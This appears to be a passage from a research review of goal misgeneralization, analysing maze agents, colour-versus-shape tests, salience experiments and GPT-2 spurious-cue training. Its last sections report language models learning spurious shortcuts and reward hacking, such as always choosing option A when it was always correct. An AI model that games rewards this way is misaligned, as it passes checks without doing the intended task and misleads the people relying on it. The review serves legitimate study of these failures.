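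Evidence from inside the 5 × 5 network supports this. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the network's last image-processing layer, which consists of many channels, each a grid of numbers computed from the image. High values in one channel amounted to "go right", and in another to "go up". The analysis used mazes where the mouse stood at a fork between the cheese and the corner and the "right" channel was highly active. When the cheese was in its training region, it was to the right in 98 per cent of these mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, it was to the right in only 33 per cent; in the rest, the corner was to the right. The mouse went right 98 per cent of the time in both cases.

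The channels also affect behaviour. With the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting the "up" channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. But the signal varies with the maze layout, so it is not a constant push to the right. The network carried over a way of computing directions that had been reliable only when the cheese was near the corner used in training.

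**More frequent reward for the proxy** could plausibly explain Keys and Chests, but it can't explain the other two cases. When the coin is always at the end of the level, and the cheese always in the corner square, the agent reaches the object and the place at the same step and for the same reward. In the 5 × 5 mazes, the proxy was rewarded less often. According to *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization*, the maze generator always leaves certain squares open, and in all but the smallest mazes at least nine of them lie in the 5 × 5 region. The corner square therefore holds the cheese in at most about one training maze in nine, yet the network was still drawn towards the top right. Heading towards the corner did, however, bring the mouse close to the cheese.

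Several results show that agents can pick up small objects like the cheese, which counts against the explanation that the object is too small to see. The network receives an image of 64 × 64 pixels for a grid of 25 × 25 squares, so a piece of cheese covers about 6.5 of 4,096 pixels. But placing coins randomly in only 2 per cent of levels made an agent miss far fewer of them. In another version of the maze, agents learned to reach a yellow gem that was in a different place each time.

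Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a different team's CoinRun agent, found a feature in the network that seemed to detect coins and a critic that seemed to value them. When jbkjr and Langosco ran that agent in levels with a moved coin, it ignored the coin just as theirs did, and the critic generally no longer attributed positive value to the coin. Jacob Hilton, the earlier study's lead author, cautioned that the agent had been trained on a slightly different version of the game. He added that the value might have dropped because the coin feature was less active or because it had less influence on the critic. In either case, the agent ignored the moved coin, and its coin feature makes it very unlikely that it was simply unable to detect coins.

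For the maze, Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the image. Subtracting this difference from the activity made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) suggest that the network may already detect the cheese so well that strengthening the signal doesn't change the mouse's behavior.

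These results show that the networks could detect the cues they ignored, but those cues may still have been harder to learn than the ones they used. Wolnitza and Dellen's networks could learn the symbols in their images, yet ignored them when dots were also present. The 5 × 5 maze network had to locate the cheese to earn its reward. The network trained with the cheese always in the corner square did not, so it may represent the cheese much less clearly.

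No single explanation covers all three games. A rule that needs no cue best explains the actor's behavior in CoinRun, while more frequent success best explains the behavior in Keys and Chests. For the corner-seeking mouse, the evidence shows at most that the corner was in some way easier to find than the cheese, which a salience account would also predict.

### Salience as an explanation after the fact

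Langosco and colleagues aimed to show that goal misgeneralization happens, and they did not measure the salience of the coin, the wall, the cheese or the corner before training their agents. Any claim that the corner was more salient than the cheese therefore rests on fitted salience.

The maze experiments also had no step like enlarging the birds in the Waterbirds pictures. The researchers changed where the cheese was and how often, but not how conspicuous it was. Their 2021 version does list a possible cause close to extractability, which is that a proxy is more likely if it is easy to predict and the true reward is computationally hard to predict without it. Testing this would have required measuring how hard each is to predict, using networks not yet trained on the task.

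### One mouse, two destinations

Turner and colleagues' study of the 5 × 5 network suggests that asking which single proxy the network learned may be the wrong question, because the same network went to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and sometimes to neither.

To find out what the choice depended on, Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside its training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict from the layout whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Three distances reliably predicted the outcome, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was greater.

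| Information used for the prediction | Mazes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The distance between the cheese and the top-right corner matters most. Turner and colleagues show one maze in which the mouse detoured four squares for cheese near that corner, and another in which it did not detour two squares for cheese further from the corner. The same pattern appeared in all 13 networks trained with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. The straight-line distance to the cheese is a surprising predictor, because an agent that only maximizes discounted reward should be affected by the number of steps and not by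 straight-line distance. The researchers are less confident about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps, since the two distances are strongly correlated.

The network also contained a representation of the cheese that influenced its choices. In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activity with activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent if it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to a chosen spot, although this worked less well for spots far from the route to the top right.

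A reader of the post by Turner and colleagues asked why they described such a channel as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the network takes the cheese to be. A reply argued that a motivation has to be built out of such parts, so changing the apparent position of the cheese is one way of redirecting it. The distinction matters for a salience forecast because a probe that reads the position of the cheese from these channels would show that the cue is highly extractable, but not that the mouse leaves the cheese behind in more than a quarter of the mazes.

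If Mini and colleagues are right that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, ranking the cheese and the corner by salience can't predict most of the mouse's behavior. The cheese looks the same in every maze, so its salience, as a property of the cue, can't explain why the mouse takes it in some mazes and not in others.

The best reply is that the two cues were not equally good in this network's training. With a 5 × 5 region, the corner square and the cheese were in different places in most training mazes, so the network had to follow the cheese to earn its full reward. With a 1 × 1 region the two were always in the same place, and with a 2 × 2 region they were never more than a step or two apart. Those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top right region, so for them we can say that the location cue won. Wolnitza and Dellen's classifier likewise began to use both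 cues only once the dots were sometimes misleading. The evidence from the mazes is thin, though. It comes from one network for each region size, and Mini and colleagues mention the two smallest regions only to explain why they left those networks out of their analysis.

The mixed behaviour may also come from a single rule, "head for the top right, and take the cheese when it is close". This rule would have earned full reward in nearly every training maze, and it roughly describes what the mouse did later. A forecaster who listed only "cheese" and "corner" as candidates would have missed it, whether we call it one goal or two.

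How the network came to combine the two cues is unknown. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization* offers the "wild guess" that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn to go to the cheese, and that training stopped before the old habit had disappeared. If so, salience could still matter by determining which cue the network learns first. Testing copies of the network saved at different points in training would show whether it learned to go to the corner first.

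Given the reply, the question still makes sense for cues that always coincide in training. For networks like the 5 × 5 one, a forecast has to give a probability for each kind of conflict test. The 71.4 per cent figure applies to cheese placed at random outside the training region, and it would have been higher if the researchers had kept the cheese closer to the corner. One salience score per cue can't account for this effect of distance, so the forecaster would also need a rule for how the mouse's choice changes with the layout of the maze.

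## Do agents follow colour or shape when the two conflict?

Colour and shape are easier to study than a corner because both belong to the rewarded object and an experimenter can change either one. Langosco and colleagues tested the two against each other in another version of their maze. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location did not predict the reward. In the test, the maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

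This seems to fit Scimeca and colleagues' finding that classifiers almost always used colour when several cues predicted the label equally well. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task, and many of them switched to the line when it was green instead of red (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

### Objects that vanished from the image

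Ramanauskas and Şimşek started with the original code and looked at the images the network received. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels before shrinking it to the network's 64 × 64. In the largest mazes, each square ends up two or three pixels wide, and a thin diagonal line can disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible in about half and the gem in about a fifth. When visible, each consisted of one to four coloured pixels. The gem and the training line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

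So the agent probably had no red line to choose in about half of the tests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak for this reason. To estimate roughly how much the difference in visibility could matter, suppose that the two objects disappear independently, and that an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see and otherwise reaches either one equally often. Then 40 per cent of mazes show only the gem and 10 per cent show only the line. The agent splits the other 50 per cent evenly, so it reaches the gem first 65 per cent of the time. The observed 89 per cent is too far above 65 per cent to be luck, so the agent probably does have a real preference, but a weaker one than a comparison with 50 per cent suggests.

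The yellow line must often have been invisible during training too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a search routine for those levels, such as following the left wall, in addition to learning to approach the line.

### A smaller maze and a baseline for accidents

To remove these flaws, the researchers drew new lines and gems in pure colours and fixed the maze at 5 × 5 squares, which made both shapes visible in the shrunken image. They removed dead ends so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and they ended each test episode when the agent first touched an object. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours.

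The researchers usually trained agents in batches of 100 that differed only in their seed, which set both the network's initial weights and the training levels. They then tested every agent in a batch on the same 1,000 levels, recording which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average and a randomly moving one about 96, so the researchers could use step counts to tell a changed preference from a loss of competence.

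In such a small maze, an agent on its way to one object often reaches the other by accident. To measure how often, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object in about 20 per cent of levels. An agent should therefore reach the gem first in about 80 per cent of levels if it pursues only the gem, and in about 20 per cent if it pursues only the line.

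Scores above 80 per cent suggest that an agent is avoiding the other object. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background chose it over a blue or green line more than 80 per cent of the time, and the researchers suspect that these agents treated the other lines as walls. The 80 per cent ceiling doesn't apply to the original result of 89 per cent because that figure comes from larger mazes and excludes forced crossings.

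### From a red line to a green one

With a red line and a yellow gem, the first batch of 100 agents behaved much like the original one. Most strongly preferred the gem, although several navigated well and had no preference. When the line was green instead, many of the agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to navigate.

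An agent that treats both red and green simply as "not yellow", as a person would, should choose the gem in both tests if it follows colour and the line in both if it follows shape. The network, however, receives three separate grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. A yellow object has high values in the red and green channels and low values in the blue one. During training, an agent could therefore find the yellow line by using the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward did not favour any of these options.

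On a black background, where an object shows up only in the channels that make up its colour, the consequences are easy to work out:

| Conflict test | Agent that uses only the red channel | Agent that uses only the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both |
| Green line or red line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line |

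Ramanauskas and Şimşek conjecture that the agents that preferred the green line to the gem were the ones that had learned to use the green channel. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gem is just as bright as the line in that channel. An agent that reliably chooses the line must also be sensitive to its outline, or at least its size. The same agent would choose the gem over a red line, which it can't detect, so it would appear to follow colour in one test and shape in the other.

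The researchers suspected that the red and green tests had come out so differently because the colours in the maze's background textures are unevenly spread over the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results of the two tests were much more alike. When choosing between a green line and a red line, the agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

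The channel explanation also predicts that agents which prefer the green line to the red line will prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the 100 agents confirmed this, with the first preference accounting for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). The researchers had expected a closer relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have relied mainly on shape and secondarily on colour.

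Another result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because yellow and red lines look the same in the red channel. Instead, about half of the agents pursued the line and half pursued the gem, and the researchers do not know why. The yellow line's green component may have put some agents off, since agents from this batch also seemed to avoid green lines, but this is a guess.

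### Rare agents among 512

The largest batch had 512 agents trained to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to solve the task. The researchers tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects and then searched the results for unusual behaviour.

Only one of the 512 agents, Agent-439 (named for its training seed), strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating competently. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly preferred purple lines. Two agents did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another agent had no colour preference and was competent in every test.

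Anyone who searches this many results for extremes will find some. The researchers dismiss one apparent outlier, whose preferences were circular but all close to 50 per cent, as a statistical artefact. But Agent-439's strong preference is real, because with 1,000 test levels per pair, chance moves a measured preference by only a percentage point or two. It is much less certain how often training produces such an agent, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, a study with 100 seeds has an 82 per cent chance of missing this kind of agent.

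### What the channels and seeds mean for a forecast

A forecaster who measured the line's salience in the full-size picture would have missed that the agent often couldn't see the line. Forecasters have to measure the image that enters the network, after any shrinking and with the actual backgrounds, because the same red line can stand out against one texture and nearly disappear against another. This applies to both availability and extractability. For example, a probe trained on full-size images would be tested on a different task from the agent's.

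The choice of cues matters as much as the choice of measure. A probe that distinguishes yellow objects from others might show that "yellow" is highly extractable, but this score wouldn't predict which agents will choose a green line over a yellow gem. The forecaster would have to list "bright in the red channel" and "bright in the green channel" as separate cues, and a person looking at the maze would be unlikely to think of those categories. Even for this simple task, Ramanauskas and Şimşek identified them only after the green line had produced a surprising result, so the channel explanation is also fitted salience.

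The forecast also has to be a distribution over agents rather than an average, because agents trained identically except for the seed choose different objects. If half of the agents pursue only the line and half pursue only the gem, they reach the line first in 50 per cent of levels on average, the same as if every agent were indifferent. But someone training a single agent would get one with a strong preference in the first case and one with no preference in the second.

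Probing a particular agent's network before training might narrow the forecast for that agent, since the probe could measure whether the red or the green channel is easier to read in its network. Whether this would help depends on why the choice of seed matters. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the initial weights and the training levels together, so their results don't show which of the two leads an agent to rely on one channel. If the levels are mainly responsible, probing the untrained network would reveal little about which object the agent will choose.

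### What supervised research would have predicted

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) provides the closest supervised counterpart to the maze agents. Its image networks came to represent the cue that was easier to read from them before training. For pictures of coloured and textured shapes, colour was easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. The experiment measured what the networks represented, not how they resolved conflicts, but its natural prediction is that the maze agents will follow colour. Most agents did so in the test with a red line, but many did not in the test with a green one.

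*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* would probably have led a forecaster to predict that agents would follow shape. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and showed it an object along with two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour. The network represented the object of the same shape as more similar in 68 per cent of cases with photographs from a psychology laboratory and in 97 per cent with photographs from the web. The score also varied with the random seed. Across 15 networks with almost identical accuracy, it averaged 63 per cent on the laboratory photographs, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

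*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is compatible with this finding, because it compared shape with texture, not colour, and a network can rank texture above shape and shape above colour. Its test images included a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, a standard network went by shape in 22 per cent of cases, while people did so in 96 per cent. The networks also recognized greyscale pictures about as well as coloured ones, which suggests that they didn't depend much on colour. The experiment provides little evidence about how an agent would choose between a red line and a yellow gem.

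The training data explain much of the disagreement among the supervised studies. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label, the share of shape choices rose from 22 to 81 per cent. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that replacing random crops, which often cut off part of an object's outline, with central crops raised the share of shape choices from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent in one network.

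The most direct evidence on colour and shape comes from *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018). Small networks that learned to name objects by shape also judged unfamiliar objects by shape, while networks that learned to name them by colour judged by colour and needed less data to learn to do so.

Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, found that whether a reinforcement learning agent followed colour or shape depended on which words it had learned. The agent received a one-word instruction in a simulated room and earned reward for bumping into the right one of two objects. Some words named shapes and others named colours, but some made-up words were ambiguous. For example, "dax" might always go with a black pencil, so it could mean either "black" or "pencil". In the conflict test, the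 agent heard "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. After learning eight colour words and eight shape words, it tended to choose by colour. After learning 20 shape words and no colour words, it chose by shape.

Hill and colleagues suggest that colour has an initial advantage because it is directly present in the pixel values, while the network must compute shape from them. They attribute the preference for shape found by Ritter and colleagues to ImageNet's labels, many more of which depend on shape than on colour. The maze agents started from random weights and had never learned such labels, so networks trained on ImageNet are a poor guide to their behaviour.

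Even classifiers trained from scratch solve a different problem from the maze agents. A network that sorts objects by colour has to tell red, blue and green apart. The maze agents only had to find the one object that wasn't a wall, the background or the mouse, so any signal that separated the line from its surroundings was enough. This may be why contrast in a single channel mattered more than colour as humans see it.

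*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that shape usually had more influence than colour. Its agents also began with random weights, so previous training can't explain this result, but several differences in design could. Each square containing an object took up 16 × 16 pixels, which made shapes far easier to make out than in the original maze with the yellow line. Square size matters less in the comparison with Ramanauskas and Şimşek, whose squares were about 13 pixels wide. One of the three training colours was black, the same colour as the walls, which made black objects hard to find by colour and pulled the average towards shape.

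The other two colours, red and blue, each used a single channel. The background in this study can't have been black, since agents learned to find black objects on it. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear dark in the green channel, and an agent that used this channel would go to either. It would then seem to follow shape, but partly because of the choice of colours and background. On a black background, an agent that had learned to find a red cross through the red channel couldn't detect a blue cross in that channel.

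The overall ranking also hides differences between objects. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, while one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Each result came from a single seed, so some of this difference may be chance. If the difference holds up, whether an agent follows colour or shape depends on the particular colour and shape, even within one maze, and a forecast has to specify both.

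## Does making a proxy easier to extract make agents more likely to follow it?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek learned only after training that their agents were using individual colour channels to locate objects. In two other experiments, researchers controlled or measured salience before training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how many input channels encoded a proxy object's position for a maze agent. Cruz and colleagues measured how easily a probe could read cues from a language model before training it with reinforcement learning.

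### A dish in one channel or six

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a maze of 13 × 13 squares containing a mouse, a piece of cheese and a dish. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing for reaching the dish. In most training levels the cheese lies on the dish, so a mouse that heads for the dish gets the full reward. In the remaining share α of levels, the cheese and the dish are usually in different places, and the episode ends without reward if the mouse touches the dish first.

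The agent receives a stack of grids of zeros and ones, called channels, instead of a picture. The walls, the mouse and the cheese each have one channel, while the dish has D identical channels, six in most of the experiments. The extra copies add no information, so they don't make the dish a better predictor of reward, but they should make the dish easier for the network to detect.

The network's first layer multiplies each channel by weights and adds the results. If the weights start random, independent and of similar size, the combined weight of six dish channels is typically √6, or about 2.4, times as large as the cheese's single weight. The six weights also receive the same corrections during training, so their sum changes about six times as fast as a single weight. The extra channels therefore work much like the amplification factor in Hermann and colleagues' experiments with classifiers.

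The design avoids several problems of the earlier maze experiments. No object vanishes when a program shrinks the image. The dish can be anywhere, so an agent won't find it by following a constant rule such as "go right". When the cheese is on the dish, pursuing either goal earns the reward at the same step, so neither is rewarded more often or sooner.

With a single dish channel, agents trained the standard way, on levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture, did fairly well on distinguishing levels even when α was small. Adding channels made them significantly more likely to misgeneralize. With six channels, they pursued the cheese if α was about 1 per cent or more, but at 0.1 per cent they still misgeneralized after the usual 200 million steps. To check that the low scores came from pursuing the dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the trained agents with a reward for reaching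 it. Agents that scored badly on cheese scored well on the dish, and they remained competent in levels where the cheese and dish were together.

With one dish channel (D = 1) and α = 0, nothing in training distinguishes the cheese from the dish, so agents averaged over many seeds must choose each equally often, although an individual agent may strongly prefer one. A middling score at D = 1 therefore does not show that the agents had picked out the intended goal. The effect of salience is the shift away from this even baseline as D rises.

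A good test of salience should also show that the preference reverses when the cues swap salience. Because of this symmetry, it would have to reverse at α = 0, where giving the cheese six channels and the dish one would be the same experiment with the names exchanged. Among the studies of agents, this is the best evidence that the more salient of two cues shapes the goal when both predict reward equally well.

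The evidence comes from one artificial environment, though, and the researchers never probed the network to measure how much easier the extra channels made the dish to extract. They chose six channels because they expected a clearer case of misgeneralization. The effect went in the direction they expected, but the experiment gives no way to predict from the number of channels how likely an agent is to choose the dish.

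### Why salience matters most when counterexamples are rare

The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues explains why the number of channels could matter so much when α is small. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average in training. So if α is no greater than ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible return can end with such a policy.

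The loss after training can be much larger. If a share β of levels is then distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy loses more than C in each of them, the same policy loses more than βC on average. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training loses more than 0.9 afterwards.

At α = 0.001, the best dish-seeker earns at most a thousandth less than the best cheese-seeker. Since the reward barely favours either, the network's inductive bias (its tendency to learn some solutions over others that fit the training data about equally well) can affect which goal the agent learns.

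Under these training settings, the agent gets little evidence. Each round of updates uses 32,768 steps from 256 mazes running in parallel, so 200 million steps amount to about 6,100 rounds. If each round uses 256 new levels, the agent sees about 1.6 million levels.

| Share α of distinguishing levels | Expected number per round | Expected number in all of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 156,000 |
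| 1% | 2.6 | 15,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1,560 |
| 0.001% | 0.0026 | 16 |

Longer training reduced misgeneralization, as one would expect from the theorem if more training narrows the margin ε. With six dish channels and α = 0.1 per cent, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less, even after 1,500 million steps. At 0.1 per cent, at least, the salient dish seems to have delayed learning about the cheese rather than prevented it. Anyone making a forecast based on salience would therefore have to specify how long the agent will train.

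The share needed also depended on the proxy. In another version of the maze, which had no dish, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Agents kept going to the corner unless α was at least about 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the six-channel dish. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that 2 per cent was enough to make agents miss far fewer coins.

The two mazes differ in ways other than cue salience, so we can't conclude that the corner is more salient than a dish with six channels. Because every maze is the same size, the corner is always at the same spot in the input, and a mouse can follow a rule such as "go up and left" without any cue. Walls fill only about a quarter of the squares, so such a rule may get a mouse quite far. The penalties also differ, because touching the dish ends the episode, while a mouse that reaches the corner can still go on to the cheese.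 With a discount factor of 0.999, arriving 20 steps late reduces the reward by only about 2 per cent. A policy that visits the corner first therefore loses little reward as long as it eventually gets to the cheese, so training does less to discourage going to the corner.

### Replaying the levels where the agent does badly

The number of dish channels mattered much less when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels with high regret. Regret is the difference between the return an optimal policy would get in a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that runs to the dish has regret close to 1 if the cheese is elsewhere and within reach, but close to 0 if the cheese is on the dish.

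The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. One method also alters copies of these levels, for example by moving a wall or the mouse's starting position. The researchers estimated regret using either the length of the shortest path to the cheese or, more realistically, the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. If the agent pursues the dish, distinguishing levels accumulate in the store, so the agent trains on many more of them than expected from α.

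With more dish channels, these methods increased the share of distinguishing levels by about as much as before, and the agents' scores stayed similar. The researchers suggest that extra channels may affect how the policy responds to a level, but don't stop the methods from detecting its high regret. So the bias towards the dish may remain, but the agent now sees enough counterexamples to overcome it. The methods still need some counterexamples to start with, because they have nothing useful to replay if α is zero and the alterations never separate the cheese from the dish.

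The relevant number for a forecast is therefore the share of distinguishing levels among those the agent actually trains on, which can be much larger than their share in the original mixture. A forecast based only on α and D would have overestimated misgeneralization in these agents.

### GPT-2 and cues measured in bits

Cruz and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model that others had already fine-tuned on film reviews. They gave it the start of a review with a short prefix containing the cues, and it wrote a continuation. PPO training rewarded positive text if the prompt contained the target cue and negative text if it didn't. For a prompt x and a continuation y, the reward was

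R(x, y) = M(x + y) if x contains the target cue,

R(x, y) = −M(x + y) if it does not,

where M is another language model's score for how positive the combined text is. The researchers then rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

Before this training, they probed the model for each cue and divided the MDL of the spurious cue by that of the target cue, as Lovering and colleagues had done. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. The ratios ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 across six tasks that used sentiment, and from 0.29 to 3.42 across four that used toxicity.

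The researchers trained the model without counterexamples, so each prompt contained both cues or neither. They then tested it on conflict prompts, which contained only one of the cues. The higher the MDL ratio, the more reward the model earned on these prompts. This is measured salience, because the researchers had the ratio before reinforcement learning began and it indicated which cue the model would use.

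Two of the tasks use the same pair of cues in opposite roles. One cue is a hyphen at the start of the prompt, and the other is whether the number of spaces near the beginning is even. When the number of spaces determines the reward, the ratio is 0.19 and the model does badly on conflict prompts. When the hyphen determines the reward, the ratio is 5.64 and the model does well on them. The simplest explanation is that the model follows the hyphen both times. This comparison is more informative than one between unrelated cues because only the cues' roles change.

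Cruz and colleagues then added counterexamples, which were prompts with only the spurious cue, for which the model should write negative text. They tried counterexample shares of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 and looked for the share at which the model earned a high reward on these prompts.

| Target cue | Spurious cue | MDL ratio | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |
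| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The article "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign after a number sign | Number sign | 1.33 | 0 |
| Dollar sign at the start | Number sign | 1.58 | 0 |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | 0 |

The six tasks fall in the predicted order, but the thresholds are rough. A threshold of 0.5 means only that a share of 0.2 was too small and 0.5 was enough. The tasks with ratios of 0.57 and 0.65 needed shares that differ by a factor of five, yet their ratios differ by only 0.08, with an uncertainty of about 0.05 in each. Six tasks can support a ranking, but not a formula for the share a new task would need.

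### What GPT-2 may have learned instead

For the task with spaces, the model's success at a share of 0.5 probably came from always writing negative text rather than from counting spaces. At that share, half of the training prompts contain only the hyphen, a quarter contain both cues and a quarter contain neither, so always writing negative text is right for three quarters of the prompts, including all the counterexamples. Cruz and colleagues suggest this explanation because the reward on prompts with both cues dropped sharply. The counterexamples stopped the model from relying on the hyphen, but they don't seem to have taught it the target cue.

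The researchers also discarded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither cue, because training had evidently not produced a good policy. Separating incompetence from reliance on the wrong cue is reasonable, but prompts with neither cue call for negative text, so this filter keeps a model that always writes negative text and removes one that always writes positive text. The paper doesn't report how many runs the filter removed, which makes it hard to judge how much it affected the correlations.

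Prompts with only the target cue never appeared in training and gave mixed results. More counterexamples raised the reward on these prompts in the task with ratings, but generally not in the other tasks with hard-to-extract targets. One possible reason is that "write positive text only if both cues are present" fits every training prompt as well as the intended rule does, so counterexamples with only the spurious cue can't distinguish between the two rules. A forecaster who considered each cue only separately would miss this rule.

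Cruz and colleagues suggest that the task with ratings went better because its cues are specific words at fixed positions. GPT-2's earlier training may also have helped. A model trained on many film reviews probably already tends to write more favourable text after "9/10" than after "2/10", but that training would not have linked an even number of spaces with praise.

Cruz and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch, rewarding it for writing rising or falling sequences of digits. They reused four pairs of cues from Lovering and colleagues and again found that harder targets needed more counterexamples. But when the target was that the first and last digits match, the MDL ratio was 0.29, compared with about 0.001 in Lovering and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different networks and data, so cues that are described the same way can have ratios more than a hundred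 times apart, which makes it risky to apply a threshold from one experiment to another. Cruz and colleagues did not compute ratios for the larger version of GPT-2 they tested, and used those of the smaller one instead.

In all these tasks, the prompts come from a fixed set. GPT-2's answers affect its reward and its next update, but not which cues appear in later prompts or how often the cues occur together. In this respect, the experiment is closer to supervised learning than to navigating a maze. It shows that extractability still matters when rewards replace labels, but it provides much less evidence about agents whose actions determine which cues they encounter.

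### Shortcuts in larger language models

No published study appears to have repeated this test on a larger language model by measuring the extractability of competing cues and then training the model with reinforcement learning. Later studies find that larger models learn shortcuts, and they suggest that factors other than extractability also matter.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, more than 50 times the size of the smaller GPT-2, that could use web search and Python. Half of its 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. They added a cue, such as the tag "[REFERENCE]" or a line resembling a web index label, to every factual question. They trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

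They then added the same cues to mathematical problems, where searching is useless. The web-index cue raised the share of searches from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent on one set of school-level problems, and from 2.7 to 22.6 per cent on harder problems. Before the training, the cues had almost no effect on searching.

Cues that suggested programming had much weaker effects. When the researchers added the tag "[CODE]" to the factual questions, searches on mathematical problems rose by at most 0.1 percentage points. With "[REFERENCE]", they rose by 7.7 points on the harder problems and 20.1 points on the easier ones. Both tags are a single word in brackets at the start of the question, so a probe could probably detect them about equally easily. If so, extractability doesn't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues attribute it to meaning, since "reference" fits web search better than "code" does.

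The model also had to learn to use the tool before a shortcut could form. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent during training, while its accuracy on mathematical questions hardly changed. Cues attached to the mathematical questions didn't produce a comparable shortcut to using Python. Whether a shortcut forms also depends on which part of the task the model masters, so it can't be predicted from the cues alone.

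How reliably the cue predicted web search also mattered. Yang and colleagues used an instruction to put the final answer between tags as the cue, and varied the share of cued training questions that went with web search. Searches on the harder problems rose by 21.7 points when the share was 100 per cent, by 11.7 points at 80 per cent and not at all at 70 per cent. It is uncertain whether there is a threshold between 70 and 80 per cent, because each condition had only one seed and 30 training steps. Unlike going to a dish, searching needn't reduce the model's reward, since the model can ignore the result and still answer correctly.

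In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained ten language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The answer's position was a cue that required almost no extraction, and always choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problems. On new problems with shuffled options, a 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 99 per cent of the time and was right only 26 per cent of the time. When trained with shuffled options instead, the same model was right about 67 per cent of the time.

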